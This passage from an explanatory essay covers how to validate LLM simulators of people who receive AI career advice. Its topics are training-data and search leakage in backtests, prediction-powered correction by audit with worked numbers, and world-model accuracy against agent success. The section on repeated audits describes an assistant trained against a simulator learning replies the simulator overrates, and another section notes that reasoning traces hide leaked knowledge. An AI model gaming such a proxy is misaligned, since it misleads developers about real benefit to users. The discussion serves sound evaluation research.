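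Official records avoid both problems for some outcomes. Chetty, Fogel and Katz (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used income tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what people in job-training programmes would have earned without the training. Their machine-learning models had 60% less error than the methods in earlier work. Chetty has a stake in these methods because he leads an organisation that uses them to invest in training programmes. Similar predictions could be compared with the earnings of someone who joins a start-up, but tax records don't show whether that person is happier.

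### What a simulator would have had to predict

To match this trial, a simulator would have had to predict the 16-point difference in how many people reported following the advice, the brief dip in well-being, and that about 6–8% of people in every group, with or without personal advice, would cross a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. A simulator that predicted three-quarters of people would follow the advice and be happier as a result would have done well at predicting how many followed it, but badly at predicting the effect on their well-being.

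No published study appears to compare a simulator's predictions with these results. Bean and colleagues compared simulated patients with real participants, but those participants were acting out medical scenarios. Vivalt's study is closer to the missing comparison in one respect, because she scored model forecasts against the measured effects of real interventions. For each effect, the models also produced a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the results fell within these ranges. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict. But the models made these forecasts from detailed research plans, not by simulating people receiving advice.

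A simulator that always predicted no lasting effect on well-being would match this trial's results almost exactly. Comparing a simulator with the trial could therefore show that it invents benefits, but not that it can recognise advice that helps.

The study also couldn't test for missed harms, because a safety filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Removing those replies was right, but it means evidence about dangerous advice has to come from elsewhere, such as records of advice people have already received.

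A developer could still run the comparison with an older model such as GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff is September 2024, ten months before the trial began. Newer models may have been trained on the results.

### How the answers leak into tests on past events

Testing a simulator on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but the test is valid only if those outcomes weren't in the simulator's training data. Telling the simulator to ignore them isn't enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, nine models were told to use only information from before 2023 when forecasting events that their training data probably covered. The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage these forecasts had over forecasts of events that the training data couldn't have covered.

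The older questions might have been easier, so the paper also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a lower (better) Brier score than GPT-5.1, whose data did not (0.136 versus 0.204). On later questions that neither model's training data covered, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the leak. The written reasoning of models trained to reason at length stayed within the date limit 98.8% of the time, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did.

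Web search can also leak answers to the model. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* found that, for 41% of questions, searches using Google's date filter still returned at least one page that gave away the answer. On 93 such questions, a model scored 0.244 without search, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it (lower is better). Nearly all of the apparent benefit of search came from leaks. The effect on a whole test would be smaller, because the researchers chose these questions for having a page that revealed the answer.

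Some leaks are difficult to filter out. A 2016 article about North Korea was harmless, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a 2023 missile launch. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because a "yes" couldn't be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Similarly, if a developer in 2026 tests a simulator on whether start-ups will survive until 2030, the only questions with known answers are about start-ups that have already failed.

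The paper also warns that events from the same period are connected. A hundred career moves from one year all depend on the same job market, so a simulator that assumed a boom could score very well by luck.

One remedy is to search only copies of the web saved before the event. A stricter one is to use only events that happened after the model's release. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the date of each claim behind a forecast and rewrites the forecast if it relies on later information. This should catch leaked facts that appear in the stated reasoning, but it may miss knowledge of the outcome that influences the forecast without being stated.

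Even a test without leaks usually covers only what happened to people who made one choice. Past randomised trials are more useful because they also show the difference the choice made.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small audit

Following 10,000 people is expensive, and simulating them is cheap. A developer can simulate all 10,000, follow a random sample of real people, and use the errors in that sample to correct the simulated average. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes it as

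$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

The first term is the average prediction $f$ over $N$ simulated cases with descriptions $\tilde X_i$. The second is the average difference between the observed outcome $Y_i$ and the prediction over $n$ audited cases with descriptions $X_i$.

Suppose the average simulated benefit is 0.60 over 10,000 cases. In 400 audited cases, the simulated benefit averages 0.62 and the observed benefit 0.45. The simulator is 0.17 too high in the audit, so the corrected estimate is

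$$0.60+(0.45-0.62)=0.43.$$

The answer is slightly below the observed 0.45 because the audited people had slightly better simulated prospects than the full group.

"Benefit" here must be something the developer can observe for each person, such as whether they are better off after a year by an agreed measure. Nobody can observe how much better off a person is than they would have been without the advice. The developer can estimate the average difference by assigning replies at random, correcting the average benefit for each reply, and subtracting one corrected average from the other.

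The correction can work even if the simulator is inaccurate, but the audited cases must be a random sample of the same population as the simulated ones. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the bias cancels because the two simulated averages, here 0.60 and 0.62, estimate the same quantity. The simulator also must not have learned from the audited outcomes. The observed outcomes must be right too, so dropout and false reports can bias the corrected estimate.

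*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) argues that developers should identify the kind of mismatch before correcting it. The simulator may misjudge how people respond, which the audit can fix. Or the simulated group may contain the wrong mix of people, such as too many with savings, and then the developer also has to reweight the cases.

The simulated cases usually add little precision. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was about as precise as 11,275 human decisions at best. The example above would gain about as little under plausible assumptions. If the standard deviation is 0.50 for observed outcomes, 0.30 for predictions and 0.47 for the differences between them, the standard error is

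$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47^2}{400}+\frac{0.30^2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.024.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.48. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 445 observed cases, so the ten thousand simulated people would add about as much precision as 45 real ones. The audit would be useful mainly for showing that the simulator's estimate was 0.17 too high.

Predictions can also make a randomised trial more precise without biasing it. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, take the part of each prediction that ordinary background data doesn't explain and multiply it by a factor that averages zero. If half the participants receive a reply, the factor is −1 for them and +1 for the rest. Because the reply is assigned at random, prediction errors cancel on average. *Leveraging Large Language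 Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that a similar guarantee can fail if the model has already been exposed to the trial's outcomes.

### Why the audit has to be repeated

The correction of 0.17 applies to the replies the assistant was giving during the audit. Suppose training against the simulator then raises the simulated benefit from 0.60 to 0.75. Subtracting the old correction gives an estimated benefit of 0.58, up from 0.43. But if the assistant has learned replies that the simulator overrates by 0.40, the true benefit is 0.35, and training has made the advice worse.

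In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one assistant's replies to fit a curve that corrected a cheap AI judge's scores to match those of a more expensive one, then tested the curve on four other assistants. It worked for three, including a near copy of the original and an assistant built on a stronger model. For the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average.

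The experiment used GPT-5 as the expensive judge, so it doesn't show how large the error would be against real outcomes. A deliberately unhelpful assistant is an extreme case, but training that exploits the simulator could also invalidate a correction estimated before that training.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing a small sample from each new assistant and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. If it isn't, developers should refit the correction or stop reporting absolute scores. With career advice, each new audit means another wait for outcomes, which limits how often developers can retrain the assistant and still know whether it has improved.

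### Accurate predictions and better decisions

A simulator's accuracy may also be a poor guide to how much it helps an assistant. Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* with a small model that played text games. They trained one version to predict what it would observe after each action. They trained another the same way but replaced the correct answers with observations from unrelated moments in the games. The table shows each version's accuracy at predicting observations and its success rate on a single attempt.

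| Game and training method | Prediction accuracy, correct answers | Prediction accuracy, swapped | Success, correct answers | Success, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, rewards | 57.0% | 27.3% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Household chores, imitating a teacher | 59.1% | 43.8% | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| Science experiments, rewards | 71.7% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Swapping the answers lowered prediction accuracy by 15 to 62 percentage points but lowered task success by less than 3 points. The science result means little, because both versions failed almost every task. The household results are more informative, because the untrained model succeeded only 11.5% of the time. Even rewards decided by a coin flip raised success to 30.4%, achieving nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct answers. The trained versions considered more possible actions and got stuck in loops less often, which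 probably explains much of the improvement.

A developer who saw only that training improved both prediction and success could easily have concluded that one caused the other. The experiment doesn't show that accurate predictions are useless for choosing between actions, though, because these agents didn't choose by comparing predicted outcomes.

The household agent that Gao and colleagues tested in November 2026 did choose that way. It finished 66.4% of tasks with predictions from a trained world model, 61.7% with predictions from an untrained one, and 70.4% with the true next states. Better predictions helped here, but perfect ones would have added only four more percentage points.

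They then built these comparisons into training, which raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% with about the same amount of real experience. During training, the method repeatedly tries alternative actions in the game and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have matched real results. This tests the simulator on the decisions it will influence. For the start-up offer, a similar test could give similar people different replies at random and check whether the replies the simulator rated higher led to better results.
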